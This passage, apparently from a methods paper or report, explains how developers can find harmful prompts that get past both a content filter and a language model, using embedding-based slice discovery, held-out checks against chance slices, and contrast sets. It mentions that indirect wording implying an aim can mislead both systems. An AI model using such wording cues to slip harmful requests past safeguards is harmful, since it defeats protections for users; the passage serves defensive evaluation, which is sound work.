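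The embedding also has to represent the cue. Suppose the 5,000 harmful prompts in the example fall into 20 subjects of equal size, and the 100 joint misses are spread evenly among them. An embedding that captures only the subject yields 20 groups with five joint misses each, all at the average rate of 2%. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *ProbeLLM* when they grouped language models' wrong answers to questions on many subjects. They therefore embed each question together with a description of the error, and compare failures with the most similar questions that the model answered correctly. A developer could likewise compare each joint miss with the closest harmful request that one of the two systems stopped. If both concern the same subject, a difference in wording should stand out. But ProbeLLM uses only questions with checkable answers, and harmfulness has no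 such answer key.

The filter's own activations could also serve as the embedding. In Domino's benchmark, a classifier's activations generally worked poorly for finding slices, but they came much closer to the best embeddings when the weakness was reliance on a correlated cue. A classifier that relies on a cue probably represents it, so the activations of a filter that follows wording may separate blunt from mild requests better than a general-purpose embedding does.

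Small counts also produce false slices. Suppose an algorithm divides a pool of 500 harmful requests, ten of them joint misses, into 20 groups of 25. Even if the joint misses are scattered at random, there is about a one-in-five chance that some group contains at least three of them, six times the average rate. An algorithm that tries many ways of grouping the pool is more likely to find such a group by chance. Developers can guard against this by searching for groups in one half of the pool, then measuring each group's joint-miss rate in the other half. That measurement should include every request that fits the group's description, whether or not it got through.

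A slice that passes this check shows only that a feature and the joint misses occur together. Contrast sets are better than slice discovery at confirming a cue, though worse at proposing one. If a slice is described as "requests that imply their aim", editors can state the aim plainly in each joint miss, leave the rest unchanged, and run both versions through the filter and the model. If the filter now flags the request and the model refuses it, the original wording misled both. If only the filter's verdict changes, the model answered for some other reason, and retraining both systems to ignore wording would not fix the model's failure.
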